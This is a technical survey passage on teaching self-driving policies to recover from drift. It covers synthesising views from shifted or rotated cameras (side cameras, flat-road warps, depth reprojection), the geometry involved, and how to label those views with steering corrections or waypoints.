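
All the values are low, partly because the network was trained on real images and then tested on simulated ones. Without a remedy, it lost most of its accuracy at the new mountings, an average drop of 0.14. Viewpoint augmentation restored all or nearly all of the lost accuracy, while the random rotations helped less, and hardly at all at a pitch of +5°. The results slightly overstate the benefit of viewpoint augmentation, because Klinghoffer and colleagues transformed 25%, 50% or 100% of the images and report the best of the three for each mounting. The best share was always 25% or 50%, and they suspect that transforming every image does harm because the transformed images are imperfect.

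Unlike drift, changing how a camera is mounted changes which map in the car's coordinates is correct for a given image. A network that doesn't account for a camera pointing 12° to the side will place an object 30 m away about 6 m from its true position on the map. This is closer to concept shift than to covariate shift. When the car drifts, the camera stays fixed to it, so the images are unfamiliar but the correct map for each one is the same as before.

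Klinghoffer and colleagues found that when the camera's yaw differed between training and testing, Lift-Splat-Shoot produced maps rotated by that difference, and that rotating them back would reduce the error. This particular error would not arise when the car itself has turned within its lane, because the camera and the car's coordinates turn together.

The results with the original mounting parameters apply better to a drifting car, because its mounting parameters do not change. Giving the network the original parameters recovered nearly three quarters of the average loss, so much of the loss came from unfamiliar parameters rather than unfamiliar images. The remaining loss came mostly from changes of pitch. The experiments did not include sideways shifts, and they measured how well the networks located objects, not lane markings. They are good evidence that perception can depend heavily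 on the camera's pose, but they probably overstate how much a small drift would harm it.

Viewpoint augmentation for drift has to cover a range of positions at once. Klinghoffer and colleagues came closer to this in a further experiment, where they trained a network on half original images and half images from three new viewpoints. It scored 0.206 on the viewpoints it was trained on and 0.178 on the others in the table, so the benefit extended to viewpoints outside the training set.

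### What freezing itself costs

Jaeger and colleagues tested the effect of freezing a pretrained encoder directly, though in imitation learning. They first trained their network's encoder, which combines camera and lidar data, on perception tasks alone: depth, segmentation and the outlines of other vehicles. They then trained the network to imitate the expert. Its driving score was 54 when the encoder kept learning and 44 when the encoder was frozen, compared with 50 for a network trained in a single phase.

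This 10-point gap does not measure the effect of missing off-path views, because the training data apparently included such views in all three cases, taken from a camera shifted by up to 1 m and turned by up to 5°. The evidence for this is that the single-phase network has the same results as a model that Jaeger and colleagues had developed with such views. The errors also suggest a different problem. With the frozen encoder, the car completed more of its routes (97% against 92%) but hit other vehicles more often (1.21 times per kilometre against 0.79). A car that misjudged its place in the lane would more likely have failed to complete its routes.

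The perception tasks had probably left out something the policy needed in traffic, which the encoder could still learn when imitation training was allowed to update it. The difference between the two scores is imprecise, because the frozen version's score had a standard deviation of 6 across three training runs. The result also doesn't show what would happen under reinforcement learning, where the head is trained on states the agent itself reaches but the signal for improving the encoder is weaker.

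### Pretrained perception in systems from 2026

Limited computing power is now another reason to freeze pretrained networks. In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) used 3.1 million samples of expert driving to teach a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text, to plan a path. They then froze the image encoder and the language model because they lacked the computing power to train them further. Instead, they used reinforcement learning in CARLA to train a small additional network to correct the planned path. This network could move the path sideways at four points and change the target speed, both within fixed limits.

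After 100 million training samples from 64 parallel simulators, the driving score on a benchmark of long routes rose from 18 to 40, and the share of routes driven successfully rose from 0 to 25%. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce large gains even with a frozen encoder pretrained on expert driving. The design may have helped, because an agent that can only correct a reasonable plan probably strays less during training than one that begins with random steering, so its encoder has to handle fewer unfamiliar views. But the encoder was the same before and after reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show how much its features limited the agent.

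Other recent systems avoid applying reinforcement learning to camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis et al., 2026) uses it to train a teacher that receives the exact positions of lanes and vehicles. A camera-based student then learns to copy the teacher while driving in a simulator that draws the world as plain boxes and lines. The student's training therefore includes situations caused by its own mistakes. This training updates both its encoder and its head.

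The student still had to learn to interpret real images. Rowe and colleagues paired recorded camera frames with simple drawings of the same scenes and trained the encoder to produce the same features for both. They froze the head and let the encoder learn, the reverse of what Toromanoff and colleagues did. In a closed-loop simulator built from real scenes, a student trained this way scored 33.2. Without feature matching, the score was 18.5, and when the head could change as well, it fell to 15.8.

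Freezing the head helped because it had already learned to recover, and training it on recorded frames of ordinary human driving could have undone some of that learning. Those frames also gave the encoder few real off-path views. Rowe and colleagues still found an advantage on the NAVSIM-v2 benchmark, which scores planned paths first from recorded positions and then from altered ones. With a simple version of the network, the student scored lower than a behaviour-cloned equivalent at the recorded positions (60.9 against 65.2) but higher at the altered ones (45.5 against 38.4). The student seems to have gained some robustness by matching the features of an encoder trained off-path, although the head's own training may account for part of the difference.

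*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi's electric-car division, also describes a teacher trained by reinforcement learning and a student that uses cameras. The student's encoder first learned from web and driving images to reproduce the features of several general-purpose vision models. During driving training, the encoder stayed frozen except for small adapters (added weights that can slightly modify its features). The student learned only from recorded frames and never drove in a simulator.

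On the same benchmark, the student scored 84.1 at the recorded positions and 60.8 at the altered ones. Adding 237,000 simulated scenes from outside the usual range of driving raised its score at the altered positions to 69.1 but lowered its score at the recorded ones to 82.3. Most of the original 23-point drop probably reflects harder driving situations rather than a failure of perception, because the teacher, which needs no camera, also fell from 84.1 to 65.4. The extra scenes must have improved more than perception too, since the student then outscored the teacher at the altered positions.

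## How is a view from a shifted or rotated camera made?

Toromanoff and colleagues could place their extra camera anywhere around the autopilot because CARLA can render the scene from any position. A recording from a real road contains only the images its cameras took, so to get the view from a metre further left, engineers need either a camera there or a way to compute the view from an image taken elsewhere. The computation is easier when the camera only rotates, because near and far objects then move across the image together. When the camera moves sideways, near objects move further than distant ones, so the computation requires some knowledge of distance.

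### A second camera, real or simulated

Extra cameras can record a shifted view directly, with no computation. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) describe the NVIDIA system that became PilotNet. They put three cameras behind the windscreen of the car that collected training data. The left and right cameras record what the centre camera would see if the car were further to the left or right. The trained policy drives with the centre camera alone.

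Side cameras take real photographs, so poles, parked cars and reflections have the right perspective. But the three cameras provide only two shifts, both smaller than half the car's width, and no rotations. They also have to be on the car during recording, which rules out older footage from a single camera.

The shifts are small, but a network can detect them. Bojarski and colleagues (2020) describe an early test in which a network learned to tell which of three cameras on the bonnet had taken an image.

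In a simulator, the second camera can be virtual. Jaeger and colleagues attached one to the expert's car in CARLA, and it recorded a second image with its own labels at every time step. During training, they loaded the moved camera's image half the time. This method can produce any shift or rotation of the camera without distortion, because the rendering engine has a complete 3D model of the scene, but it requires rendering and storing every frame twice.

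The result still differs slightly from the view of a drifting car. The main camera in this set-up sits at the back of the roof, and its image includes the bonnet, which hides stop markings painted on the road once the car is on top of them. The bonnet stays in the same part of the image when the car drifts, but shifts when the camera moves relative to the car.

### Turning the camera

Computing a new view from an existing image starts from the rule that links points in space to pixels. Put the origin at the camera, and let $X$ point right, $Y$ down and $Z$ straight ahead, all in metres. The point $\mathbf{X}=(X,Y,Z)^\top$ appears in the image at column $u$ and row $v$, where

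$$Z\,\mathbf{x}=K\,\mathbf{X},\qquad \mathbf{x}=\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K=\begin{pmatrix}f&0&c_u\\0&f&c_v\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $K$ contains the camera's focal length $f$, measured in pixels, and the pixel $(c_u,c_v)$ that lies straight ahead. Written out, the rule is $u=c_u+fX/Z$ and $v=c_v+fY/Z$. Because the point's position enters only through the ratios $X/Z$ and $Y/Z$, a pixel determines the direction of a point but not its distance.

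Now move the camera by a vector $\mathbf{t}$, measured along its old axes, and turn it by a rotation matrix $R$, which converts coordinates from the old axes to the new ones. From the new camera, the point has the coordinates $R(\mathbf{X}-\mathbf{t})$. Substituting $\mathbf{X}=Z K^{-1}\mathbf{x}$ gives the new pixel $\mathbf{x}'$:

$$\mathbf{x}'\;\sim\;K R K^{-1}\mathbf{x}\;-\;\frac{1}{Z}\,K R\,\mathbf{t}.$$

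The sign $\sim$ means that the two sides are equal after dividing each by its third entry. Distance appears only in the second term, which is zero if the camera's position does not change. A pure rotation therefore requires only the matrix $KRK^{-1}$, which is the same for every pixel and does not depend on the scene.

When the camera turns left by an angle $\theta$, a point at an angle $\alpha$ to the right of the image centre moves from column $c_u+f\tan\alpha$ to column $c_u+f\tan(\alpha+\theta)$. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a yaw of 5° moves points near the image centre by about 87 pixels, whether they are 5 m or 500 m away. The movement grows towards the edge of the image, to about 114 pixels at 26.5° to the right, which is the edge of the 53° strip that PilotNet used in 2020.

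The first NVIDIA rotations ignored this difference and moved all pixels left or right by the same amount. The team added rotations after testing a small wheeled robot on a bicycle path. The robot's network had trained on shifted views but not rotated ones, and the robot drifted off the path after a few tens of metres. Bojarski and colleagues report that it could follow the path once the training data included these approximate rotations.

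Toromanoff, Wirbel and colleagues (2018), in *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera*, made the uniform movement exact by projecting the image onto an upright cylinder. They used one camera in the middle of the front bumper, with a horizontal field of view of 190°. On a cylinder, the column is proportional to the angle $\alpha$ instead of its tangent, so a yaw of 5° moves every column by the same number of pixels. Cropping the picture further to the left or right therefore simulates a turn.

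Cropping works only if the source image extends beyond the crop. Turning a 53° crop by 5° either way requires a source image that spans at least 63°. A fisheye lens leaves plenty of room, but an ordinary front camera may not.

In *DriveSuprim*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2025) get the extra width from the other cameras that many cars now carry. They place the front-left, front and front-right images side by side and cut out a window that moves with the chosen angle. This "pseudo panoramic view", as they call it, is only approximate because the three cameras are at different positions and point in different directions. Their main aim was to balance the data, not to teach recovery from drift. The car turns by more than 30° in only 8% of the recorded trajectories in their dataset, and rotating the view creates more examples of large turns.

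Rotating the image also doesn't exactly reproduce the view from a turned car. PilotNet's standard camera position is 1.77 m in front of the rear axle, so if the car turns by 5° about that axle, the camera also moves about 15 cm sideways. A pure image rotation leaves out this sideways movement.

### Shifting the camera over flat ground

If the camera moves a distance $s$ to the right without turning, the general formula reduces to $u'=u-fs/Z$. With $f=1{,}000$ pixels and a shift of 1 m, a point 10 m ahead moves by 100 pixels and a point 50 m ahead by 20. A yaw of 5° would move both by about 87 pixels, so rotated images cannot replace shifted ones. For a point 11 m ahead, the shift and the yaw produce nearly the same movement, so a policy can tell an offset from a yaw error only by comparing the road at different distances.

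The formula needs the distance $Z$ for every pixel, and a single photograph doesn't contain it. The oldest solution is to assume that everything below the horizon lies on a flat road. Let $H$ be the camera's height above the road and $\mathbf{n}=(0,1,0)^\top$ the direction straight down, for a camera that points horizontally. Every point on the road then satisfies $\mathbf{n}^\top\mathbf{X}=H$. Since $\mathbf{n}^\top\mathbf{X}/H$ equals 1 on the road, we can multiply $\mathbf{t}$ by it without changing anything, and the distance drops out:

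$$\mathbf{x}'\;\sim\;K R\left(I-\frac{\mathbf{t}\,\mathbf{n}^\top}{H}\right)K^{-1}\,\mathbf{x}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying the matrices gives one 3 × 3 matrix, called a plane-induced homography, that moves every road pixel to its correct place for any combination of shift and rotation. Computing it requires the camera's height, angle to the road and focal length, which engineers can measure once.

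For a sideways shift, the homography is simple enough to check by hand. A road point at distance $Z$ appears $fH/Z$ rows below the horizon, so its row determines its distance, and

$$u'=u-\frac{s}{H}\,(v-c_v),\qquad v'=v.$$

Each row moves sideways in proportion to how far it is below the horizon. With a camera 1.5 m above the road, the point 10 m ahead is 150 rows below the horizon. A shift of 1 m moves it by 150/1.5, or 100 pixels, as before. The point 50 m ahead is 30 rows below the horizon and moves by 20 pixels.

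Pomerleau used this geometry for ALVINN around 1990 to replace a simulator. He had first trained the network on 1,200 synthetic road scenes, which took about six hours to compute. Multi-lane roads and off-road driving would have required much more complicated scene generators. He switched to training the network on live camera images while a person drove.

In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau made 14 shifted and rotated copies of each 30 × 32 pixel image and adjusted the steering direction for each copy. The original and its copies replaced 15 older images in a store of 200. Learning to drive a road this way took about five minutes at 4 mph. Pomerleau's 1991 paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, describes a simpler version without rotations. It makes seven copies on each side, 25 cm apart, and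 shifts pixels at the bottom of the image further than those at the top.

NVIDIA's 2016 system combined the warp with its side cameras. To create a view for which it had no camera, it warped the image from the nearest camera, which shortened the movement the warp had to simulate. If the side cameras were 50 cm from the centre, for example, a view from 60 cm to the left would need a warp of 10 cm instead of 60. The system treated everything above the horizon as infinitely far away.

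The 2020 version of PilotNet kept the flat-road warp but chose among its cameras at random, so that the distortions would vary between training examples and be harder for the network to exploit. The team also used the warp to convert all its data to one standard camera position. To test the warp, they took images from two known camera positions, warped one to match the other, and checked that subtracting one from the other left almost nothing.

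Chen, Li and Huang (2018), in *Building an Autonomous Lane Keeping Simulator Using Real-World Data and End-to-End Learning*, also started from the image from the nearest of three cameras. To measure the cameras' position relative to the road, they used the markings of a flat car park, which they measured by hand, because the usual checkerboard would have had to be impractically large.

Toromanoff and colleagues could not apply the row formula to their cylindrical images, so their 2018 system worked pixel by pixel. It calculated where on the road each pixel below the horizon would lie, subtracted the sideways shift, and copied the colour from the corresponding place in the original image.

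These systems used similar ranges of movement:

| System | Source of the new view | Sideways shift | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALVINN, with rotations | Warp from one camera | Random, up to 1.25 m | Random, up to 6° |
| ALVINN, shifts only | Warp from one camera | Fixed steps, up to 1.75 m | None |
| NVIDIA, 2016 | Warp from the nearest of three cameras | Normal, twice the spread of human drivers | Normal, twice the spread of human drivers |
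| Fisheye system, 2018 | Warp and crop from one camera | Normal, standard deviation 0.45 m | Normal, standard deviation 5° |
| Jaeger and colleagues | Second camera in CARLA | Random, up to 1 m | Random, up to 5° |

For the human spread of 20 cm, NVIDIA's rule gives a standard deviation of about 40 cm, close to that of the fisheye system. If shifts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 45 cm, about 1 augmented image in 38 is shifted by more than a metre. With the human spread, the same calculation gives 1 frame in 1.7 million.

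Toromanoff and colleagues avoided larger shifts for three reasons. Distortions grow with the shift. On a multi-lane road, a large shift can put the car in the next lane, where the corrected steering label no longer makes sense. And in their experience, a car at ordinary speed left the road before its wheel angle differed from the human driver's by 5°.

### Objects that stand above the road

The flat-road assumption fails for anything with height. Take a point at height $h$ above the road, below the level of the camera. It appears $f(H-h)/Z$ rows below the horizon, the same row as a road point at the greater distance $Z/(1-h/H)$. The warp therefore treats the point as further away than it is and moves it too little:

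$$\text{movement in the warp}=\left(1-\frac{h}{H}\right)\times\text{correct movement}.$$

A point at half the camera's height moves half as far as it should. Points at or above the camera's height do not move at all, because the warp treats them as infinitely far away.

If the same camera as before shifts by 1 m, the whole of a lamp post 10 m ahead should move by 100 pixels. In the warped image, its foot moves by 100 pixels, but a point 75 cm up moves by only 50, and everything from 1.5 m upwards stays where it was. The lower part of the post therefore leans at about 34° from the vertical, while the upper part stays upright. The angle depends only on $s/H$, so posts at every distance lean equally, although the leaning part of a distant post is only a few pixels tall.

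A lower camera makes the problem worse. With a camera 1.5 m above the road, a number plate 40 cm up moves 73% of the correct distance. Toromanoff and colleagues' fisheye camera was about 50 cm above the road, so the plate would move 20% of the correct distance, and most of the bodywork of nearby cars would not move at all. Toromanoff and colleagues note that the artifacts affect other road users but not the road surface, which matters most for steering.

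The same formula also gives a movement 20% too large where the road dips 30 cm below the assumed plane. Braking may tip the camera down by 1°, which shifts everything in the image up by about 17 rows. If the warp still uses the old horizon, it moves the road point 50 m ahead by only about 8 pixels instead of 20.

In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues wrote that the distortions were not a big problem for training. In 2020, they reported that networks could learn to use them as clues to the camera's shift.

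### Reprojection with a depth map

A depth map, which gives a value of $Z$ for every pixel, removes the need for a flat road. Goff and colleagues used one for the shifted real frames in which their openpilot policy practised. The procedure follows the general formula directly:

1. Estimate the depth $Z$ of every pixel in the recorded image.
2. Place each pixel in space at $Z K^{-1}\mathbf{x}$.
3. Calculate its coordinates as seen from the new camera, $R(Z K^{-1}\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{t})$.
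4. Project it into the new image with $K$. Where two points land on the same pixel, keep the nearer one.
5. Fill the remaining gaps, either from earlier frames or by inpainting, which means inventing plausible content.

Using a depth map allows any combination of shifts and rotations, including moving the camera forwards or up. Lamp posts stay upright, provided the depth map is right. If it places a post at 11 m instead of 10 m, the post moves by 91 pixels instead of 100. This error is much smaller than in the flat-road warp, which treats a point on the same post at half the camera's height as if it were 20 m away.

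The gaps in step 5 are a new problem. If a parked car 10 m away hides a wall 50 m away, then when the camera shifts 1 m, the car moves 100 pixels in the image and the wall moves 20. This leaves an 80-pixel-wide strip that the original camera never saw. A flat-road warp leaves no such gaps inside the image because it stretches the existing picture across them. Its missing areas are at the edges, which turned black in Chen and colleagues' images and had to be cropped.

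Goff and colleagues list other limits. Reprojection moves surfaces but not the light on them, so night scenes contain visible errors. Other drivers do not react when the simulated car swerves towards them. The errors grow with distance from the recorded position, so the camera must typically stay within 4 m of it. That is ample for staying in a lane, but it limits changes of speed, because a car travelling 2 m/s slower than the recorded one falls 4 m behind in 2 seconds.

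Newer methods build a model of the whole scene from many frames, for instance with 3D Gaussian splatting, and render new views from it. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) uses test images rendered from real recordings with OmniRe. The images show the road from a camera 1 m further forward, 1 m higher or 70 cm lower, or tilted by −10° or +5°. The camera is never shifted sideways or yawed, so the images test changes in how a camera is mounted more than drift within a lane.

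*RAP* (2025) replaces photographic images with simple 3D graphics. It redraws recorded scenes from the car's own position, altered positions or another vehicle's position, which produced more than 500,000 training samples. The graphics show every object in the log in the correct perspective but, like the plain drawings that Rowe and colleagues used, they do not look like real camera images.

### Policies that read several frames

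The formulas so far each create a single image. Many policies read several recent frames and infer the car's motion from the differences between them, so the movements added to those frames have to be consistent with each other. If two frames are 0.1 seconds apart and the second has an extra sideways shift of 10 cm, the car appears to be sliding sideways at 1 m/s. The policy would then learn to correct a motion that the label does not account for.

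The simplest way to simulate a sideways offset alone is to shift every frame by the same amount. The frames then show the view from a car driving parallel to its recorded path.

Applying the same yaw to every frame does not give a consistent history, because cars mostly travel in the direction they point. At 10 m/s, a car that points 5° to the left of the lane moves 87 cm to the left every second. If every frame has a yaw of 5° but stays on the recorded path, the car appears to be skidding. To be consistent, the frame from one second ago has to come from 87 cm further right than the current one, and the frame from two seconds ago from 1.74 m further right. The current frame needs only a rotation, which can be done without depth, but the older frames need large sideways shifts, which require depth.

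Flat-road warps can also create false motion between frames. As the simulated car drifts, the warp shifts the road surface by the correct amount, but it shifts a point at half the camera's height by only half the correct amount and doesn't shift the roofs of tall vehicles at all. A policy that estimates motion from the images may therefore register nearby traffic as moving sideways relative to the road.

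Toromanoff and colleagues wrote in 2018 that, as far as they knew, combining past frames with this kind of augmentation was an open problem. Their network took one frame at a time as input. They mention another group's network that used past frames to choose the speed but not to steer.

Rendering a complete drive avoids inconsistency between successive frames, which matters for Goff and colleagues' policy because it uses image features from the last two seconds. The simulator renders each frame from the position the simulated car has reached, so the frames show a path the car took.

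*RAP* alters the whole recorded path before drawing any images. At each moment, it moves the expert's position by a chosen distance sideways and another lengthwise, then adds a little random noise. For a policy that reads several frames, the offsets have to change smoothly, and the noise has to be very small or vary slowly. With frames 0.1 seconds apart, a random jump of 2 cm between neighbouring frames already looks like sideways motion at 20 cm/s.

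## What label should a view the expert never had carry?

Every training image needs a target output. For a recorded frame, the target is what the expert did next, but there is no record of what the expert would have done from a shifted or rotated viewpoint. Engineers can calculate part of that target from geometry, and they have to decide for themselves how the car should return to the expert's path.

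### Labels that follow from geometry

Perception labels describe the scene, so moving the camera either changes them in a known way or, as with the color of a traffic light, doesn't change them at all. If the camera moves 1 m to the left and turns 5° to the left, the label for lane offset changes by 1 m and the label for yaw error by 5°. The 3D outline of another car shifts and rotates by the same amounts in the opposite direction. CARLA can render a new segmentation for the moved camera. With a real recording, engineers can warp the old segmentation along with the image, so the two still match even where the warp makes lamp posts lean.

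Labels for the objects in view need more care. A pedestrian hidden behind a van may come into view when the viewpoint shifts a metre to the left. If annotators saw only the original image, the pedestrian has no label, and training teaches the network to ignore him. A simulator avoids this problem because it stores the position of every object.

### Steering corrections

Action labels are not as easy to obtain. The simplest method adds a constant to the expert's steering. Sharma, Kuwajerwala and Shkurti (2021), in *Augmenting Imitation Experience via Equivariant Representations*, used this method in CARLA with three forward-facing cameras. On a steering scale from −1 to 1, they added 0.05 to the autopilot's command for the left camera, a correction to the right, and subtracted 0.05 for the right camera. For a simulated drone, the correction was a turn of 0.03 radians, or 1.7°.

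A geometric rule called pure pursuit shows what such a constant leaves out. Choose a point on the desired path at a distance $L$ from the car, called the look-ahead, and steer along the circular arc that leads there. Let $x$ be the point's distance ahead of the car and $y$ its distance to the side, so that $x^2+y^2=L^2$. The arc starts in the direction the car is pointing, so the centre of its circle lies directly to the side at a distance $R$, the turning radius. The point is on the circle if $x^2+(y-R)^2=R^2$, which simplifies to $L^2=2yR$. The curvature, which is one divided by the radius, is therefore

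$$\kappa=\frac{1}{R}=\frac{2y}{L^2}.$$

For a car 1 m off-centre and a look-ahead of 10 m, the curvature is 0.02 per metre and the turning radius is 50 m. The tangent of the front wheels' steering angle is the curvature times the wheelbase (the distance between the axles), so a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase must turn its wheels about 3.1°. Increasing the look-ahead to 20 m increases the radius to 200 m and reduces the angle to about 0.8°.

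Suppose the look-ahead is the distance the car covers in two seconds, which is 10 m at 5 m/s and 20 m at 10 m/s. A fixed correction of 3.1° is then right at the lower speed and four times too strong at the higher one. At 20 m/s, the same angle would produce a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², close to the limit of ordinary tyres. Scaling the look-ahead with speed in this way keeps the sideways acceleration at 0.5 m/s² at every speed.

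If the label depends on speed, the policy needs speed as an input. With only a single image as input, the same view can have a label of 3.1° in one training example and 0.8° in another, and the network will learn a value in between. Speed matters even without shifted views: *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving* (2023) reports that steering networks tested on 1:10 scale cars performed worse at speeds they had not been trained on, including slower ones.

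In their 2016 system, Bojarski and colleagues labeled each augmented view with the steering that would return the car to the desired position and orientation in two seconds. They expressed steering as one over the turning radius, so that driving straight is zero instead of infinity.

The steering label changes a lot if the car must also end up aligned with the lane. A single arc over 20 m brings the car to the lane centre at an angle of almost 6°. To arrive aligned, the car has to turn one way and then the other. A cubic curve that does this starts with a curvature of $6y/L^2$, three times that of the arc, so the initial steering is about 2.3° instead of 0.8°. Both labels describe a return in two seconds, and the recording cannot show which one the expert would have chosen.

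Any label made by adjusting the driver's steering also includes the driver's mistakes. ALVINN labeled each camera image and its 14 shifted copies from the driver's steering at that moment, so one steering error mislabeled 15 training examples. Pomerleau replaced five of the old examples at random in every cycle to keep such errors from building up in the training set.

### Corrections that are too strong or too weak

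A policy applies its correction again at every frame. Let $e$ be the car's offset to the left of the lane centre and $\psi$ its heading error to the left, in radians. For small angles, the aim point on the centre line is $e+L\psi$ to the right of the car's axis. Pure pursuit then gives

$$\frac{d^2e}{ds^2}=-\frac{2}{L}\,\frac{de}{ds}-\frac{2}{L^2}\,e,$$

where $s$ is the distance travelled and $de/ds$ equals $\psi$. This is the equation of a damped spring. With a look-ahead of 10 m, a car that starts 1 m off-centre is still 51 cm off after 10 m. It crosses the centre after about 24 m and overshoots by 4 cm before settling.

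The $de/ds$ term provides the damping and comes from the policy's response to the car's heading. A policy trained only on shifted views gets no labels for heading errors. If it ignored heading errors completely, the damping term would disappear and the car would weave across the lane forever, with one full swing every 44 m. But a rotated view looks partly like a shifted one, so the policy probably has some damping.

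Correcting the offset too strongly also causes oscillation. If the labels correct the offset four times as strongly while the response to heading stays the same, the overshoot grows from 4 cm to 30 cm.

Delay makes this worse, because the car acts on an image that is out of date. In this simple model, the swings grow once the car travels more than about 52% of the look-ahead before the steering responds. Shifting the labels in time relative to the images can compensate for part of the delay. *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving* reports that a network trained this way could drive faster and with larger delays.

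A correction that is too small leaves the car off-centre. Suppose a sloping road or slightly misadjusted steering has the same effect as turning the wheels an extra 0.1°. The car drifts until the learned correction cancels this error, then stays at that offset.

| Look-ahead | Steering for a 1 m offset | Lasting offset from a 0.1° error | Distance travelled before the steering responds, at the limit of stability |
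|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 12° | 1 cm | 2.6 m |
| 10 m | 3.1° | 3 cm | 5.2 m |
| 20 m | 0.8° | 13 cm | 10 m |
| 40 m | 0.2° | 52 cm | 21 m |

At 10 m/s, a look-ahead of 5 m allows a delay of only about a quarter of a second. A look-ahead of 40 m allows two seconds, but then a tiny steering error leaves the car half a metre off-centre.

### The expert's path seen from the moved camera

A policy that predicts a path can leave a controller to choose the correction. The label is then the position of the lane centre or the expert's path relative to the car, which again follows from geometry.

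Jaeger and colleagues used this approach in CARLA. They shifted a second camera by up to 1 m and turned it by up to 5°, drawing both values uniformly, and expressed the expert's waypoints and the other labels in that camera's coordinates. During training, they used the moved camera's image and these labels half the time.

If a car travels at 8 m/s, the expert's normal speed, and its waypoints are a quarter of a second apart, then on a straight road they are 2, 4, 6 and 8 m ahead, and so on. If the camera moves 1 m to the left without turning, each waypoint is still the same distance ahead but 1 m to the right. If the camera also turns 5° to the left, the waypoint that was 8 m ahead is now 7.9 m ahead and 1.7 m to the right.

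No car could follow this label exactly, because reaching the first waypoint, 2 m ahead and 1 m to the right, would require a turning radius of 2.5 m. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that the shifted waypoints are not a path an expert would take to recover, because they are just the original waypoints in the lane centre.

The car recovers anyway because the controller steers towards the first waypoint beyond a minimum distance, which is 2.25 m at speeds below 5.5 m/s and 3 m at higher speeds. In the example without rotation, the first waypoint is too close, so the controller aims at the second one, which is 4 m ahead and 1 m to the right, at an angle of 14°. When the offset has shrunk to 50 cm, the angle is about 7°. The label does not affect the car's speed, because the controller calculates speed from the distance between two waypoints, and moving the camera does not change this distance.

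With this kind of label, engineers can adjust how sharply the car returns by changing the controller, without retraining the network. But a badly tuned controller can still cause oscillation. Jaeger and colleagues note that the policy learns to recover only from errors no larger than the shifts and rotations in training.

NVIDIA made a similar change on real roads. When PilotNet switched from steering angles to trajectories, its label was at first the human driver's path and later the centre line of the lane. People had to mark the lane edges in the recordings to get the centre line. Bojarski and colleagues found that even a few wrong labels did disproportionate harm. At one point, the predicted path jittered from frame to frame, and they traced the jitter to bad labels.

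They abandoned the human path because networks trained on it with augmentation drove poorly on the road. When the target is the human path, the right correction depends only on how far the software shifted the image, which a network can infer from the distortions in the image. When the target is the lane centre, the correction also depends on the driver's own offset, typically 20 cm, which a network cannot infer from the distortions. In a test on warped video, networks trained on the human path often reproduced more than half of the recorded driver's offset from the centre, while those trained on the lane centre reproduced less than 5%.

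### Labels from a controller, and the pursuit system of 2023

Model-predictive control (MPC) can supply action labels without a human driver. It uses a simple model of how the car moves to search for the sequence of steering and throttle commands that minimises a penalty, such as distance from a desired path, over the next few moments. To label a shifted view, engineers can start the model from the shifted position and use the first command in the best sequence. The label then reflects the car's speed and steering limits, though the designer still decides how to weigh a quick return to the path against a gentle one.

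Pan, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Autonomous Vehicle Pursuit without Expert Steering Labels*, built a system that follows another car in the CARLA simulator. Their model predictive control (MPC) program minimized a combination of errors in following distance, heading and speed. The researchers ran it only to prepare the training data, because its search and the 3D detector that located the other car were too slow to use while driving.

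The system has two networks. The first estimates the other car's position and heading from a camera image and the speeds of both cars. The second converts this estimate into steering and throttle commands.

For each recorded frame, Pan and colleagues used a depth map to render 30 additional views, spaced about 20 cm apart and up to 3 m to either side, with small random changes in distance and heading. Each view needed only the other car's relative position and heading as its label, which they calculated from the detector's result for the original frame and the camera's known movement. For example, if the other car was 10 m straight ahead and the camera moved 1 m to the left, the label placed the car 10 m ahead and 1 m to the right.

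The second network learned from MPC commands on about 30,000 samples, all from the original path, and no one specified the right steering for the shifted views. The approach works only if this network responds sensibly when the car's own drift changes its position relative to the leading car. It may have learned to do this partly from bends, where the leading car appears to one side even when the follower is on course.

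The system completed 91% of its test routes on average, compared with 37% for a version trained without shifted views. A version with three real cameras 50 cm apart completed 40%. That version had both a much smaller range of shifts and far fewer images, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. When Pan and colleagues gave the second network the other car's exact position, the system completed every route, which suggests that the remaining failures came mainly from the image network. But infractions became more frequent in that test, so the second network's steering was also imperfect.

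Following a car is easier to label than following a road because the car ahead shows where to go. The method requires that car to always stay in view.

### Simulated experts in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems often use a program as the expert to compute a complete recovery path. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two such programs on scenes reconstructed from real recordings. It moved the car off its recorded path by up to 2 m sideways and 20 m lengthwise, and changed its heading by up to 20°. It then used one of the programs to compute a path from there for the policy to imitate.

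The first program searched a library of human driving for the path that best matched the car's current speed and heading and would bring it closest to the recorded car's later position and heading. A person had driven the chosen path, but in another place. The second program, a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed, had access to the true positions of all the surrounding vehicles and did not have to rejoin the recorded path. In both cases, the other vehicles reacted to the moved car.

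Tian and colleagues discarded paths that led to collisions, left the road, broke traffic rules or were physically impossible for the car. After up to five rounds of sampling, 147,000 scenes remained for the human library and 237,000 for the planner. They found the planner's labels more effective for training, even though its driving was sometimes less like a person's. The label closest to the expert's driving is therefore not necessarily the most useful. However, such a planner may react to a vehicle the cameras can't see, and Nguyen and colleagues found this kind of mismatch harmful in CARLA.

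Tian and colleagues also tried training without path labels in the simulated scenes. This is possible with a network that scores a list of candidate paths, because a program can rate each candidate for safety, progress and comfort. Several paths can then score well for the same view.

In *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025) use rewards to train a policy by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of simulated drives. Because the data are fixed, this method can overestimate the value of actions that the data do not cover. To limit these errors, they also pull the policy towards paths constructed from expert recordings.

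Other systems take the label from a learned driver, such as the teacher that Rowe and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. Goff and colleagues use a planning model that also takes the recorded future as input. *RAP* includes views from the positions of other vehicles in the recording, each with its own recorded path. Most of those drivers were on course too, so their paths add variety but few examples of recovery.

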